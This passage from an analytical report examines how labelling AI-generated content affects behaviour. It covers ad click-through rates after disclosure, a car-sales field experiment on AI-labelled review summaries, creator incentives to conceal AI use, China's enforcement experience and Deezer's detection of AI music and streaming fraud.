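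Using a standalone detector takes more effort than tapping a label. The Japanese image checker described earlier handled 31,734 checks in 47 days, about 675 a day. That is far fewer than the number of labels on Instagram, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because people who submit a picture to a checker already doubt it, and one journalist's check can inform many readers. No provider of a large generator has published comparable figures for its own detector, so it is hard to judge how much the free public tools required by the EU's Code will achieve.

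YouTube may provide a better test of whether more visible labels change what viewers do. Some of its AI labels used to appear only in a description that viewers had to expand. In May 2026 it announced that labels would appear directly below the player on ordinary videos and on top of the picture in Shorts, its short-video format. If likes and viewing time fell for AI videos when the labels moved, but not for other videos, the more prominent labels would be the likely cause.

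### Clicks on advertisements

The travel agency with the beach picture risks losing customers if it labels the picture. Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose ran real advertisements on Google's Display Network, which places banners on websites and in apps. They compared ads by human designers, human ads modified by AI, and ads created entirely by AI. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the click-through rate (the share of displays that lead to a click) was up to 19% higher for the fully AI-made ads than for the human ones, while the modified ads showed no significant improvement.

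Disclosure reversed AI ads' advantage over human ads. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that disclosed AI ads got about 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled human ads, a baseline that many summaries omit. The label itself probably reduced clicks by more than that. If human ads get 100 clicks, unlabelled AI ads get 119 and labelled AI ads get 68.5. The label therefore reduced clicks by about 42%, assuming the labelled ads were fully AI-generated.

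The estimates are less precise than they look. Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a marketing company's blog post, reports a test of 105,999 ad displays, which would produce only about 740 clicks at a click-through rate of 0.7%. With 250 clicks in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 15% or more between two groups. The drop after disclosure is large enough to be credible, but the 19% gain is close to the smallest difference such a test could detect.

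Much larger data support the idea that people click less when they recognise an image as AI-generated. *AI in disguise* analyses more than 16 billion displays and 116 million clicks from over 7,000 advertisers on one platform. Ads with AI-generated images got higher click-through rates than ads with human-made images, but only if the AI images didn't look like AI. None of the ads in that comparison were labelled. A label would remove the advantage of the AI images that didn't look like AI, because it would tell viewers how they were made.

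Real labels may reduce ad clicks less than the experiment suggests. Meta puts the "AI info" label beside the word "Sponsored" on some AI-made video ads but hides it in the three-dot menu on others. The EU's labelling duty covers only some advertisements. Adding a hidden mark to an existing system needn't reduce an advertiser's clicks until somebody turns the mark into a label people notice.

### Appointments and purchases on a car website

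Buying a car is a more serious decision than clicking. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a randomised field experiment on a leading car-sales site in Asia from 20 November 2024 to 30 August 2025. The site assigned 152,634 users to seven groups of about 21,800. One group saw no summary of customer reviews. The others saw a summary of strengths and weaknesses or of strengths only, with an "AI-Generated" label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or no label.

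| Review summary | Label | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human editor | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 1,768 | 87 |

With a balanced summary, the AI label increased appointments by about a quarter but nearly halved purchases, from one for every 25 appointments to one for every 57. The cars on the site cost about $62,000 on average, so 32 fewer sales would cost the dealers roughly $2 million in revenue over nine months.

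The researchers think buyers believed that AI had systematically processed many reviews, which made both the praise and the criticism more credible. This contradicts the usual assumption that people distrust AI. The praise brought people to the dealer, but the weaknesses counted for more when they had to commit money. The effect was stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this explanation because AI would have had more material to process.

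Choi and colleagues also conclude that the AI label increased purchases when the summary covered only strengths. The table gives little support for this, since the site recorded 87 purchases with the label and 85 with the same summary unlabeled. The 87 looks high compared with the group that saw no summary, but so does every other figure for strengths-only summaries.

The experiment shows that a label can change a decision to spend money, and random assignment makes this the strongest evidence of its kind. It doesn't show that a label on an advertising picture would have the same effect, because this label described a summary of other customers' opinions, and buyers had a particular reason to care how it was compiled. The size of the loss is uncertain, since each group made only 38 to 110 purchases.

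The trial was long enough to test whether the effect fades as people get used to the label, but the published comparison pools all nine months. Car buyers may also see the label only a few times before they decide, while Instagram users see it constantly, so an effect that lasts on a car site could still disappear in a feed.

### Do creators disclose, leave or hide the mark?

If labelled posts get fewer likes, creators have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues raise this concern about platform labelling, citing the TikTok and Copenhagen studies. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) uses an economic model to examine when creators gain from disclosing or concealing their use of AI.

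Suppose, based on the TikTok figure, that a label reduces a post's likes by 7% whoever adds it, and that the platform finds 60% of the AI posts whose creators conceal their use of AI. If the platform only labels the posts it finds, those creators lose 4.2% of their likes on average (0.6 × 7%), while creators who disclose lose 7%. Better detection alone can't make disclosure the better choice, because even a creator whom the platform always catches loses only 7%.

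Creators no longer gain by concealing AI use if the platform also halves the reach of the posts it finds. A post it catches then loses 53.5% of its likes, and concealed AI posts lose 32% on average. But if the platform finds only 10% of them because creators strip the marks first, the average loss is 5.4% and creators again gain by concealing. Xiaohongshu's restriction on unlabelled posts would therefore work only if the platform detects enough of them.

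China's experience suggests that detection is a problem. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* reviews the first ten months of enforcement after the September 2025 rules. Unlabelled AI videos still circulated on major platforms after repeated campaigns against them, and people who didn't want to declare AI use could turn to a thriving trade in tools and techniques for removing watermarks. Platforms also wrongly flagged human creators. An honest artist who is wrongly flagged could then lose as many likes as someone who did use AI, and a reach penalty would multiply the loss.

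These observations show that some creators avoid the rules, but not what share of them do. The share of deep fakes that had labels in the September 2026 audit doesn't measure how often creators disclose either, because a platform can add a label itself.

A platform's AI policy can change how much human work some creators post, an effect that studies of likes don't measure. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated artwork. Neither platform had simply introduced a label, so these results aren't evidence that labelling would bring artists back.

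The reported cancellations after Claude's watermark are almost the only observed evidence of how a mark affects people who use the generators. China's removal tools show that some users want unmarked output enough to make an effort, but not that they would switch to another generator. Removing the mark may even let them stay. A company could measure the effect by comparing renewals before and after it added the mark among customers on the same plan, preferably alongside a group whose output it marked later.

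### Deezer labels music without the generators' help

Deezer, a French music streaming service, uses software that looks for signatures AI generators leave in the sound, so it doesn't depend on companies such as Suno to mark their songs. It began detecting AI tracks in early 2025 and labelling them that June. Deezer (2026) reports that it flagged more than 13.4 million tracks in 2025. People who look for these tracks can still find them, with an AI label.

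Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. Yet they accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a company announcement. Deezer also removes these tracks from its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners may never come across them, and the low share of streams doesn't show that people avoid music labeled as AI. Many new songs by human musicians probably get few streams too, so the share of uploads is a poor guide to the expected share of streams.

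Fraud makes the streams even harder to interpret. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts, typically to collect royalties. If that share still held, and the 1% to 3% included the fraudulent streams, real listening to AI music would account for only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. A label has no effect on a program that plays songs to earn money, though Deezer's refusal to pay royalties for manipulated streams affects whoever runs it.

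The company could isolate the label's effect with data it already has. It excluded AI tracks from recommendations before it started labelling them, so it could compare genuine plays of the same tracks just before and just after June 2025, when that policy was roughly constant.

Deezer also offers evidence on what people keep when music has no AI label. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users in an eight-country survey thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% had at least one such track. These are different groups, so the figures don't show how many individuals were mistaken, but many listeners evidently have AI songs without knowing it.

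"At least one" is a low bar, however. If 0.3% of all saved tracks were AI-generated and a typical library held 300 songs, about 59% of libraries would contain one or more by chance (1 − 0.997³⁰⁰). The result also depends heavily on the detector's false-positive rate. At 0.1% per track, 26% of 300-song libraries with no AI music would get at least one wrong flag. At 0.01%, 3% would. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI music is widespread and that its tool can find it.

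In October, Deezer announced a switch that would let users exclude AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from search results, and promised it before the end of 2026. In the November Ipsos survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier. Once the switch is running, the share of users who turn it on will show how many act on that wish. That share could fall well below 41% even if respondents answered sincerely, because many users never open their settings and Deezer's recommendations already leave the music out.
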